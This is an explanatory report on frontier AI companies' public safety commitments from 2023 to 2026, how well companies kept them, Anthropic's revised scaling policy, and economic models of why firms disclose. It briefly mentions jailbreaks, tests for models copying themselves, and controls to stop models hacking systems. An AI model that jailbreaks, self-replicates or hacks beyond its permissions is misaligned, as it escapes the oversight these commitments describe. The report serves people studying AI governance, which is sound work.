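# AI companies' safety commitments: publication, outside standards and third-party verification

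## What have AI companies promised to publish, and whose standards have they agreed to meet?

A safety commitment is a public statement by an AI company that it will or will not do something specific. Since July 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI models have made four main sets of these commitments: two at the White House, one at an international summit in Seoul, and one under a code of practice attached to European Union law. The companies agreed to test their models for dangerous abilities, publish some of the results, and let outsiders examine some of their work. The four texts differ considerably in how much an outsider could hold a company to.

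### Basic terms

An AI model is the trained program behind a product such as ChatGPT. Frontier AI companies, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, train models at or near the highest level of capability so far. Nobody has settled exactly where the frontier begins. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which companies agreed to in Seoul and which AGORA, a public database of AI policy documents, reproduces, defines frontier models as general-purpose models that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced ones. European law uses computing power instead, and presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The experts who chaired the drafting of the European safety rules assumed that the rules would cover only 5 to 15 companies. But in a statement printed with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security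 Chapter*, a web copy of those rules, they warned that hundreds of models might pass the computing threshold within a few years.

AI companies publish most of their safety information in two kinds of document, safety frameworks and system cards. A safety framework is a company's standing policy on which dangers it tests for, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and what it will do when a test shows one. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI calls its own the Preparedness Framework. A system card comes out with a particular model and reports the tests the company ran on it and the safeguards it added. Readers need the framework to know what the company has agreed to do about a test result, and the system card to know whether it applied the framework at all.

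Disclosure means giving safety information to anyone outside the company, whether the public, a regulator or a third-party assessor. A third-party assessor is an outside organisation that checks the company's models, practices or claims, and it can do this in several ways. Suppose a company's framework requires it to test whether each new model can help someone make a pathogen, and to hold back any model that scores above a set level. An evaluation is the test itself, in which someone puts questions to the model and scores its answers. An audit checks the company's claims and practices against stated criteria, using evidence that is not public. In this example, the auditor would ask for the test logs to see whether staff tested the released version of the model, and did so before its release. In an embedded evaluation, outsiders work inside the company with access to its internal systems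 and staff, as Anthropic and OpenAI pledged in September 2026 to allow. They might find an untested model that employees had been using for months.

### The White House commitments of 2023

On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to voluntary commitments, according to the American National Standards Institute's *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust* (2023). The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight commitments. Several are not about publication, such as those on protecting unreleased models from theft and marking AI-made images and sound.

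In the sixth item, companies promised to publish a report for every significant new public release. The report would cover the company's safety evaluations, the model's important limitations, its effects on societal risks such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing. Companies could hold back results on dangerous capabilities if they judged that publishing them would be irresponsible.

The companies also agreed to external red-teaming, in which people, including independent experts, deliberately try to make a model fail or do harm. The commitments do not specify how many experts must take part, what access they get, or whether they may publish their findings. The companies committed more loosely to outside standards, with each agreeing to set up or join a forum to develop and adopt shared ones. The text gives the risk management framework of NIST, the US standards agency, as an example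 and sets no deadline. The commitments took effect immediately, and the companies intended them to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues.

The July 2023 promises about particular models apply only to models more powerful overall than the "current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples. Their scope depends on what "current" means. If it means July 2023, the promises cover almost every later flagship model. If it means the day of release, a company would not have to publish a report on a new model that is slightly less powerful than a rival's.

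Eight more companies joined on 12 September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). Their version (White House, *Voluntary AI Commitments*, 2023) compares each new model with the signing company's own best model. That makes sense, since a company whose models never led the industry would otherwise have promised nothing about them. The new wording also loosened the commitments by making red-teaming and information sharing subject to the companies' contractual obligations, and by requiring companies to address the listed dangers only where relevant to a model's capabilities and use.

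Under both versions, a public release triggers the report but internal deployment does not. Internal deployment is a company's own use of a model, often before the public can use it.

### The Seoul commitments of 2024

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024. The first 16 signatories were a broader group than the White House groups. Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed, as did G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, Zhipu.ai from China, and Elon Musk's xAI. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organisations had joined by 7 February 2025.

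This time each company agreed to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by a set date, the next AI summit, which France hosted in February 2025. According to AGORA's copy of the text, the company must set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable unless reduced, explain how it chose them, and describe what it will do if a model reaches one. In the extreme case, it will not develop or deploy the model. A definition near the end adds that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, which is the closest the text comes to requiring that thresholds be testable.

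The companies committed to much less on outside checks. They agreed to consider results from independent evaluators and governments "as appropriate", and to take input on the thresholds from "trusted actors". They also agreed to explain how outsiders are involved, "if at all", in assessing the risks and the company's adherence to its own framework, which a company could do by stating that it involves nobody. They promised public transparency, but may withhold information that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit to society. They should still share the fuller details with trusted actors such as their home governments.

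### The EU Code of Practice of 2025

Independent experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, and the European Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act imposes the underlying duties, and a company that doesn't sign has to show by other means that it complies. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 signatories to the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta declined to sign, according to Bertuzzi's *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (2025). The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) states that the underlying rules applied to new models from 2 August 2025 and that the Commission was due to begin enforcing them a year later.

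The safety chapter is much more specific than anything the companies signed in Washington or Seoul. Before a company puts a covered model on the European market, it must write a Model Report, which is similar to a system card but much more detailed. In the report, the company must justify why the model's risks are acceptable and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. It must also include all evaluation results that bear on the risks, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation so that readers can judge the scores for themselves. The company must update the report at least every six months for its most capable models, with some exceptions.

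Serious incidents have separate deadlines. After learning that its model was involved, a company has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

Nearly all of this goes to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for such models, which receives the Model Report unredacted unless national security law requires redactions. The public gets a summary of the report and the framework, with sensitive material removed, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk.

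Signatories must also have independent external evaluators assess their models. According to Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), a company is exempt if it has already shown the model to be comparably safe or could not secure evaluators after reasonable efforts. Signatories are to give evaluators adequate access, which can include the model's internal activations, the reasoning text it produces before an answer, and the version with the fewest safety restrictions. Unlike the White House and Seoul texts, the Code defines independence. An independent external party has no financial, operational or management dependence on the company and reaches its conclusions free from the company's control.

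### The White House Accord of 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia, Elon Musk of xAI, Sundar Pichai of Google and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta signed as chief executives, and Greg Brockman signed as president of OpenAI. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and the Amazon founder Jeff Bezos attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft and Amazon had both joined all three earlier sets of commitments.

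The Accord fits on a page. Its core is a set of four "layers of controls and audits", which The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes in full:

1. Each company will run robust internal controls that monitor what its models can do, and how well they are aligned (whether they behave as their makers mean them to), during training and deployment. The controls cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and must ensure that models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
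2. An internal team will make sure that the controls, monitoring and detection operate as intended, and that the company fixes any problems.
3. The company will partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator, which will assess the same question from outside.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors will oversee the work, receive reports from the internal teams and the outside assessors, and ensure that the company remedies what they find.

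The companies will also meet regularly to develop safety standards and best practices. The signatories say it "may make sense" to turn these steps into law over time. The Accord is not legally enforceable, but Trump called it "morally binding".

None of the four layers requires a company to publish anything. The signatories expect the arrangement to give customers and the public confidence, but the only reports it provides for go to the board committee. The terms set no starting date, and the companies accepted neither a common auditor nor a single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* pointed out. The phrase "as intended" refers to the company's own intentions, so an auditor could find every control working as designed even if the company had designed very weak ones.

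Reactions in Washington focused on self-regulation. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as telling companies to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". Londono (2026) of the libertarian Cato Institute, in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, called the path to self-regulation a positive step in many ways, but noted that other questions of frontier AI governance remained open.

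The Accord adds little on paper to the European code for Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, which had already accepted detailed duties on monitoring and board oversight. It goes further on one point, calling for outside assurance of a company's risk management without the code's qualification "as appropriate". The change is larger for Meta, which had refused the code, and for Nvidia, which is not on the Commission's list.

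### Who could tell if a company broke its word

A promise is useful only if someone can tell when the company breaks it, so it matters to whom the company made it. Companies have made some of these promises to the public and others to a government or to other companies. The 2023 commitments had more than one audience, since the companies made them at the White House and OpenAI then published the text under its own name in *Moving AI governance forward*. Other commitments are made only to government. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) describes the voluntary review of frontier models before release that Trump set up by executive order on 2 June 2026. A company that takes part owes its cooperation to federal agencies.

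Contract partners are another audience. Outside evaluators work under agreements with the company, and large customers with their own safety requirements may do so too. Under the EU code, evaluators keep control over publishing their findings, but the company passes their reports to the AI Office only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow. A private contract can therefore limit how much others learn.

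| Promise | Made to | What others can check | What the company decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework by the summit in France (Seoul) | The public | Whether the document appeared, and when | How strict to make the thresholds |
| Report on each significant release (White House, 2023) | The public and the US government | Whether a report exists for a given model | Which releases count, and which results are too risky to print |
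| Halt a model whose risks stay above the threshold (Seoul) | The public and home governments | Very little, unless outsiders can measure the threshold themselves | Whether the model has crossed it |
| Give the AI Office a full Model Report (EU Code) | A regulator | The AI Office can check date and contents; the public cannot | What level of risk is acceptable |
| Join a forum and adopt shared standards (White House, 2023) | Other companies and governments | Whether the company joined | How closely to follow the standards |
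| Engage an outside auditor or evaluator (Accord) | The public, customers and the US president | Nothing, until the company names one | When to start, what to examine, what to publish |

The companies make the most exact promises in the table to a regulator and mostly looser ones to the public. The last column also helps show whose standards they have agreed to meet. At Seoul, each company agreed to set its own thresholds, with some advice, and under the Accord each will have an auditor check controls that the company designed itself. Outsiders wrote the procedure only in the European code, and even there each signatory defines its own criteria for acceptable risk.

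A promise that an assessor can check needs an actor, an act, a date and a form of evidence. The Accord's third layer has an actor and roughly half an act. With the rest filled in, and with invented dates, it might read:

> By 31 March 2027 the independent committee of our board will appoint an auditor that meets the EU Code's definition of "independent external", and we will publish the auditor's name and a list of the controls we apply to our models. By 30 September 2027 the auditor will test each listed control on every model we trained, used internally or released between April and June. Within 30 days we will publish the auditor's signed report, which will give, for each control, the number of cases sampled and the number in which the control failed. If we remove anything from the report, the auditor will state publicly how much we removed and why.

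On 1 April 2027, anyone could check online whether the company had kept the first part of its commitment. Checking the later parts requires the auditor's access to internal records, but the company leaves a public trace if it misses them. Publishing the list in advance also resolves the problem with "as intended", because the company can no longer decide after a failure that it never meant a control to cover that case.

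Companies can fairly object to this much precision because the science of testing models is young, a control that looks sensible now may be useless within months, and a detailed public list could help an attacker. The Seoul signatories cited the first of these reasons when they reserved the right to change their approach, but they also promised to explain such changes in public. The company could address these objections in a similar way by revising the list between audits, with dates and reasons, and describing the most sensitive controls in full only to the auditor. A harder problem is that the auditor would be testing the controls on the list, so the company could keep its promise with a list that was too short.

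## Have the companies kept their promises so far?

Outsiders can find public evidence that companies kept about half of the promises they made to the White House in 2023. For most of the rest, they can't tell whether a company broke its promise or kept it without publishing evidence. Companies have also rewritten some promises before having to keep them, most visibly when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development.

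### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies: the 15 that signed the commitments in 2023, and Apple, which signed in July 2024. The commitments don't specify what would count as keeping them, so the researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the original wording. The one on societal risks, for example, became four indicators, including whether the company "empowers" its trust and safety team. Only Google and Inflection earned that point, which required a company's documents to identify such a team and indicate that it had adequate resources, or the authority to act on risks.

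Two of the researchers independently scored every company on every indicator, 480 judgements in all, and gave a source and a quotation for each. They agreed on 76%, and all four authors settled the rest together. They counted only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024, leaving out leaks, press reports and outside analysis.

The average score was 52%. (Other versions of the paper give 53% or 54%, but the listed company scores average 52.5%.) OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. Anthropic scored 80%, one indicator behind OpenAI, but the scorers initially disagreed on a quarter of their judgements, so that gap is too small to mean much. There is a clearer gap between members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier AI safety, and the other companies. The Forum's six members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) took the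 top six places and averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged about 40%.

Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals them can run the model without its maker's safeguards. The average score was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best, each meeting two of the three indicators, and only Anthropic indicated that it had a programme against insider threats. Companies also did poorly on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, averaging 34%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models.

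Some of the high scores are less impressive than they look. The 16 companies averaged 92% on marking AI-made images and sound, but eight of them made no models that produce either and got the points automatically. The other eight averaged 84%. All 16 reported what their models can do, which they had commercial reasons to advertise anyway. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company did something contradictory elsewhere. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its work with child-safety organisations, although the researchers noted that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

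### What a zero means

The study's main limit is that it scores only what companies disclose. A company that runs a strict programme against insider theft but keeps it secret to avoid helping thieves scores zero, as does a company with no such programme. Neither has necessarily broken a promise by staying silent, because only the sixth commitment, on public reporting, includes a promise to publish. The researchers acknowledge this limit, but point out that each of the three indicators on weight security was met by at least one company, though none met all three. Other companies could therefore probably reveal more without weakening their defences.

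The score can also overstate compliance. A company gets the point for describing a good programme in a blog post, even though nobody has checked whether the programme works as described. The 52% is therefore best read as the share of promises for which companies have given the public some evidence. Actual compliance could be higher or lower.

Asking companies directly reveals a little more. A year after the first signing, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* quoted Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, who judged that most companies were technically meeting most commitments, but often weakly. For example, Google, Microsoft and Meta paid outsiders to report flaws, but their programmes excluded jailbreaks, prompts that get a model past its safeguards. Microsoft and Meta also appeared not to test whether their models could copy themselves,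 a danger the commitments name explicitly. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous cyber capabilities, which could be considered a precursor to self-copying.

### Late and missing system cards

Promises to publish reports are easier to judge, because a company has either published the report or not. But three releases in 2025 show how much that judgment still depends on the wording of the promise.

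Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and presented it as its most intelligent model. It published the model card, its name for a system card, on 16 April, so people outside the company could use the model for about three weeks without seeing the safety results. During that time, Google told the news site TechCrunch that it considered the release experimental. The White House text sets no deadline for the report, so Google could say that it had kept its promise.

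OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 without a system card, and told TechCrunch that it would not publish a separate one because GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. That explanation works only if the "current industry frontier" in the 2023 commitments means the frontier on the day of release. If it means the frontier of July 2023, OpenAI probably owed a report, since GPT-4.1 improved on the GPT-4 models of that time.

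xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 and published its model card on 20 August, six weeks later. It had never signed the White House commitments, and its Seoul commitments centred on a safety framework and did not require a report with each model. A reader who wanted to know on launch day what xAI had tested was worse off than with Gemini, but xAI had promised less.

These three cases are weak evidence that companies broke their promises and stronger evidence that the promises were badly drafted. If the promises had set the day of release as the deadline and listed the models they covered, it would be clear in all three cases whether the companies had kept them.

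### Are companies disclosing more or less?

Two regular scorecards track the companies over time. Neither measures promise-keeping directly, but they do indicate whether outsiders are getting more to judge by.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores 13 companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about building a model, the model itself, and its use after release. The researchers asked companies to report on their own practices and compiled the information themselves for six that did not, including Anthropic, Mistral and xAI. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14.

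The score of 40 is not directly comparable with earlier scores because the researchers replaced many of the indicators in 2025 and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. Much of the earlier rise also came from a change in method, which in 2024 let companies publish new information in the reports they wrote for the index. Mistral's score may have dropped 37 points partly because the company did not provide a report. But Meta and OpenAI did take part in 2025, and their scores still fell by 29 and 14 points. The researchers also found that companies had stopped disclosing some information. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power and energy used for its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

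The finding most relevant to safety is that companies tend to publish their evaluation results but often give too little detail for anyone to repeat the tests. None adequately discloses how much its training data overlaps with the test questions, so readers can't tell whether a model solved a problem or had already seen the answer.

The *AI Safety Index* (2026) is broader and relies more on judgement. Its publisher, the Future of Life Institute, is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks. For the summer edition, published in July, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, from risk assessment to information sharing. They used public material and a survey that the institute sent to the companies. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Four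 companies' grades were lower than in the winter 2025 edition, one was higher and three were the same. Mistral had not been graded before.

According to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the survey and finished in the bottom four places. Companies that neglect safety may also ignore surveys, or the reviewers may have had less evidence to credit. Mistral objected that the index doesn't suit its approach of releasing models that anyone can download and modify.

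The table sets the three assessments side by side for six companies.

| Company | White House indicators with public evidence, end of 2024 | Transparency Index, 2024 to 2025 | AI Safety Index, winter 2025 to summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | down 5 points | C+, unchanged |
| OpenAI | 83% | down 14 points | C+ to C |
| Google | 77% | down 6 points | C, unchanged |
| Meta | 67% | down 29 points | D to D+ |
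| Mistral | did not sign | down 37 points | F, first grade |
| xAI | did not sign | 14 out of 100, first score | D to F |

Merging these columns into one ranking would be misleading because the two indexes cover different periods and measure different things. Meta's transparency score halved, for example, yet its safety grade later improved. Most of the other results in the table declined or stayed about the same. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also finds that frontier companies are disclosing less.

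The institute's reviewers also concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause on their own if certain red lines were approached. They called this "moving goalposts", and a score for disclosure would not capture it.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic rewrote its promises on 24 February 2026, when it issued version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Rewriting a promise is different from breaking it, which means failing to do what the text in force requires. A company that changes the text first can then truthfully claim to comply.

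Since September 2023, the policy had required Anthropic to have specific safeguards in place if a model reached a given level of dangerous ability, such as being able to help with biological weapons. Anthropic defined the safeguards for the nearer levels in detail but left those for much more capable models largely undefined. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Version 3.0 dropped that commitment. Some of the hardest safeguards, including a high standard of security against theft, became recommendations for the whole industry. GovAI also notes that Anthropic did not lower any of the safeguards it already had.

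Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, the thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial had not settled the matter. Second, governments had moved slowly, and policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. Third, one company might be unable to meet the later requirements alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND that describes the strictest grade of security, meant to stop the most capable state attackers, as "currently not possible". The company considered defining the later safeguards so loosely that it could easily comply, but rejected the idea as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

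Anthropic has replaced the pledge with a published Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals it describes as public but not binding, and it promises to grade its own progress openly. It also promises regular Risk Reports on its models, with outside review in some circumstances.

Critics objected that a promise to stop is worth little if the company can withdraw it when stopping becomes expensive. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz listed a promise not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous among the abandoned commitments, and asked how far Anthropic had broken its promises. The LessWrong discussion of *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, as saying he would feel betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy. One reader there asked for a source showing that Yudkowsky had called the policy empty in advance.

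### The case for promises that change

Before the rewrite, Holden Karnofsky had made the general argument for revisable commitments in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024). He contrasted AI with nuclear power and medicine, where regulators can demand rigorous risk assessment because they know roughly what to measure. Nobody yet had that knowledge for AI, he wrote, and gathering it could take decades. He proposed that companies develop safety commitments as they develop software, by releasing an early version, finding its faults and improving it. On this view, a rough commitment in 2023 is better than a polished one that arrives after the danger. He asked critics to pay less attention to the lack of rigour and more to how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they list their open questions and eventually resolve them.

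Karnofsky joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the work on version 3.0, so he is defending his own decision in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). But he is unusually frank about what went wrong with the old version. He worked on the original idea in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and writes that a voluntary pause was never a core goal. METR's first post on the subject proposed an escape clause that would let a company continue if its rivals were continuing dangerous development, provided it said openly that it was doing so. Anthropic's policy had similar language. Karnofsky concedes that people could still easily get the impression of a firm promise to pause, and that Anthropic was responsible for that.

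His strongest argument is that the people judging the models knew that declaring one over a higher threshold could force a ruinous pause. He describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities and that safeguards were on track. He felt that pressure himself, though he doesn't believe the company made unreasonable calls. A goal that staff could reach worked much better. The requirement to resist jailbreaks on chemical and biological weapons was hard but achievable, and he credits it with coordinating work across many departments that would otherwise have had other priorities.

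He also argues that pausing alone would have made Anthropic look alarmist and spurred its competitors on. He accepts that a unilateral pause could be right in some future circumstances, but has little confidence that anyone can specify them in advance.

### Telling revision from retreat

In 2024, Karnofsky suggested judging companies by how often they revise their policies and whether they resolve their open questions. The first test doesn't help here, because a company that is weakening its commitments also revises often. The second is better. Anthropic left the safeguards for its later safety levels mostly undefined in 2023, and version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy made them recommendations for the industry rather than rules for Anthropic itself.

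Whether such a change is justified also depends on what the company had learned since making the promise. Anthropic had learned that its tests gave unclear answers, which is a good reason to redraw the thresholds. The risk that rivals might race ahead was not new, since METR's escape clause already covered it, and Karnofsky himself calls the poor prospects for regulation old news. Anthropic had also discovered the pressure on its judges, which it could have relieved either by dropping the pause or by letting someone outside the company decide whether a model had crossed a threshold. Karnofsky would probably reply that outside review is still experimental and suitable reviewers are hard to find.

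Loosening a rule years before it applies is also different from loosening it the week a model fails the test. Anthropic was somewhere in between. It changed the policy before declaring any model over the higher thresholds, but Karnofsky reports that its leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing them within two years. He argues that waiting until the last moment would have sent a worse signal to other companies. To check the timing independently, a reader would need the test results Anthropic had when it decided.

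On this evidence, the change to the pause pledge was a retreat, whatever its merits, because Anthropic withdrew a demanding promise and didn't replace it with anything equally strong. The rest of version 3.0 looks more like revision. Readers can test that by keeping a copy of the first Roadmap and comparing later editions with it. Some of its goals, such as launching "moonshot" research projects on security, are so vague that Anthropic could hardly miss them. Others are specific enough to check, including central records of all the company's critical AI development work and a published set of policy proposals that scale with risk. The policy allows Anthropic to change these goals, but the company promises to try not to lower them merely because it couldn't meet them. If a specific goal disappears from a later edition without a reason based on new evidence, the critics will have a much stronger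 case.

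## Why would a company publish information that could hurt it?

A company with poor safety results may still publish them if customers would otherwise assume something worse. Economists worked out this argument around 1980. Under its assumptions, nearly every seller ends up telling the truth about its product, even if no law requires it. AI companies have not reached that point, as the wide spread of their transparency scores shows. Looking at where the argument's assumptions fail for AI helps explain why companies stay silent and what might change their minds.

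### How silence unravels

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explained the idea with boxes of apples. Buyers can see that a box holds between zero and 100 apples, and they know that the seller has counted them. The seller may say nothing, or something vague, but can't lie, because anyone can open the box after the sale and count for free. If the label reads "at least six", buyers conclude that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven apples would have written "at least seven" and charged more. By the same reasoning, they conclude that a box with no label is empty. Since buyers assume the lowest number the label allows, the seller does best by printing the true number.

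The same thing happens in stages when there are many sellers. In one hypothetical market, many AI companies have safety scores spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each company knows its own score and can prove it at no cost, and buyers pay a price equal to the score they expect.

1. At first nobody publishes. Buyers know only the average, so they pay 50 for every model. A company that scores 90 could get 90 by publishing, so it does, and so does every other company above 50.
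2. The silent companies now all score between 0 and 50, and buyers pay them 25. Companies between 25 and 50 therefore gain by publishing too.
3. The price of silence drops to 12.5, then to 6.25, and so on towards zero.

A company with a score of 30 prefers to stay silent at first, when silent companies are priced at 50. It publishes once its higher-scoring rivals have published and that price has dropped to 25. In the end, only a company that scores zero has nothing to gain by publishing. Economists call this process unravelling.

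Smith's Stanford lecture slides, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, give a short proof that the process can't stop halfway. If buyers paid a price above zero for companies that stayed silent, only companies scoring below that price would stay silent. Their average score would then be lower than the price, and buyers would be overpaying.

Grossman's result holds even without competition, for a single seller with no repeat customers, who would seem to have the most to gain from misleading people. This is relevant to AI because so few companies work at the frontier. If his assumptions held, a law against lying would be enough, without laws that require a seller to disclose particular facts.

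Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion for a salesman who may withhold any of several facts about his product but may not misstate them. Milgrom noted that the conclusion assumes buyers can verify both the facts they hear and a statement like "I have reported everything I know."

Milgrom then considered a buyer who can take in only a limited number of facts. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, up to that limit. For example, if a company has run 20 equally informative safety tests and its customers will read only five results, the company will show them the best five. Customers should assume that none of the other 15 went better than the worst of those five. But a customer who doesn't know that there were 20 tests can't make that correction, and will think the model safer than it is.

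### When publishing has a price

Publishing safety results takes staff time, may require an outside check, and may reveal business secrets. In 1983 the accounting researcher Robert Verrecchia added a fixed cost of disclosure to the model. Call the cost *c*, and let *T* be the score at which a company is indifferent between publishing and staying silent. If it publishes, it keeps *T* − *c*. If it stays silent, buyers pay it the average score of the silent companies, which run evenly from 0 to *T*, so it gets *T*/2. Therefore:

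*T* − *c* = *T*/2, which gives *T* = 2*c*

If publishing costs 20, every company that scores below 40 stays silent and sells for 20. A company that scores 30 would keep only 10 if it published, whereas one that scores 70 publishes because it keeps 50. Once the cost reaches 50, the threshold reaches 100 and no company publishes.

*Discretionary Disclosure* (Richarson, 2001) summarizes another of Verrecchia's results, that more precise information lowers the threshold because withholding it does the company more harm. If this carries over to AI, better safety tests would by themselves lead more companies to publish.

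Smith also concludes from the cost model that a company would prefer to commit in advance never to disclose. Publishing doesn't raise the average price, because the good companies gain exactly what the bad ones lose. In the example, a company that doesn't yet know its score can expect to sell for 50 on average under any rule, and it keeps all of that if it never publishes. If it is free to decide later, it has a 60% chance of scoring above 40 and paying the cost of 20, so it keeps 38 on average. If it promises to publish every result, it always pays the cost and keeps 30 on average.

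This makes the commitments of 2023 and 2024 harder to explain than the publications themselves. A company with a safe model has an obvious reason to show its results. A company that promises to publish results for models it hasn't built yet gives up the choice of whether to publish them, and in this theoretical model it gets nothing in return. Something else must have made the promise worthwhile, such as pressure from governments or customers. Smith notes that society may also gain where the company loses, if the published information is useful to others.

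### When the company may have nothing to publish

Even when publishing is free, a company can hide a bad result if outsiders aren't sure that it has any result. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, sought to explain why managers withhold information even when disclosing it wouldn't affect the company's future earnings. One answer is that some managers have nothing to disclose and can't prove it, so managers with bad news can stay silent and pass for uninformed.

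Suppose 1,000 companies have safety scores that again run evenly from 0 to 100, but only half of them have tested their models. The 500 untested companies can't publish anything, and they score 50 on average. About 207 of the tested companies score below 41, averaging about 21, and don't publish their results. Buyers can't tell these two groups apart, so they pay all 707 silent companies as if each scored 41, the combined average. A tested company with a score of 35 gains six points by hiding its result.

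To find the threshold in general, let *p* be the chance that a company holds evidence, and let *t* be the threshold as a share of the scale. A company exactly at the threshold must earn the same from silence as from publishing, so *t* has to equal the average score in the silent group. That group consists of a share 1 − *p* of companies without evidence, averaging ½, and a share *pt* with bad results, averaging *t*/2. Solving for *t* gives:

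*t* = (√(1 − *p*) − (1 − *p*)) / *p*

| Chance that a company holds evidence | Tested companies stay silent below | Silent companies per 1,000 | Silent companies that are hiding a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41 | 707 | 207 (29%) |
| 90% | 24 | 316 | 216 (68%) |
| 99% | 9 | 100 | 90 (90%) |

The last column implies that a rule requiring companies to test their models makes their silence more revealing, even if it doesn't require them to publish. When half the companies have tested, a customer who assumes that a silent company is hiding something will be wrong most of the time, but when 99% have tested, the customer will be right nine times out of ten. More of the mediocre companies then publish, because customers no longer assume that a silent company hasn't tested.

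This pressure to publish works only if outsiders know that the tests took place. In *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, Dye studied investors who may or may not find out whether a company has received information. The more likely they are to find out, the worse the news must be before the company withholds it. An AI company or its assessor could therefore strengthen the pressure by announcing the date on which it finished a test. Customers would then know that results existed, even if they stayed private.

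The White House commitments already included a duty to test, but only for some models. So when OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1, customers could reasonably wonder whether the company had unwelcome results, had run fewer tests than usual, or didn't think the model needed a report. A duty to test every released model would have ruled out the second explanation.

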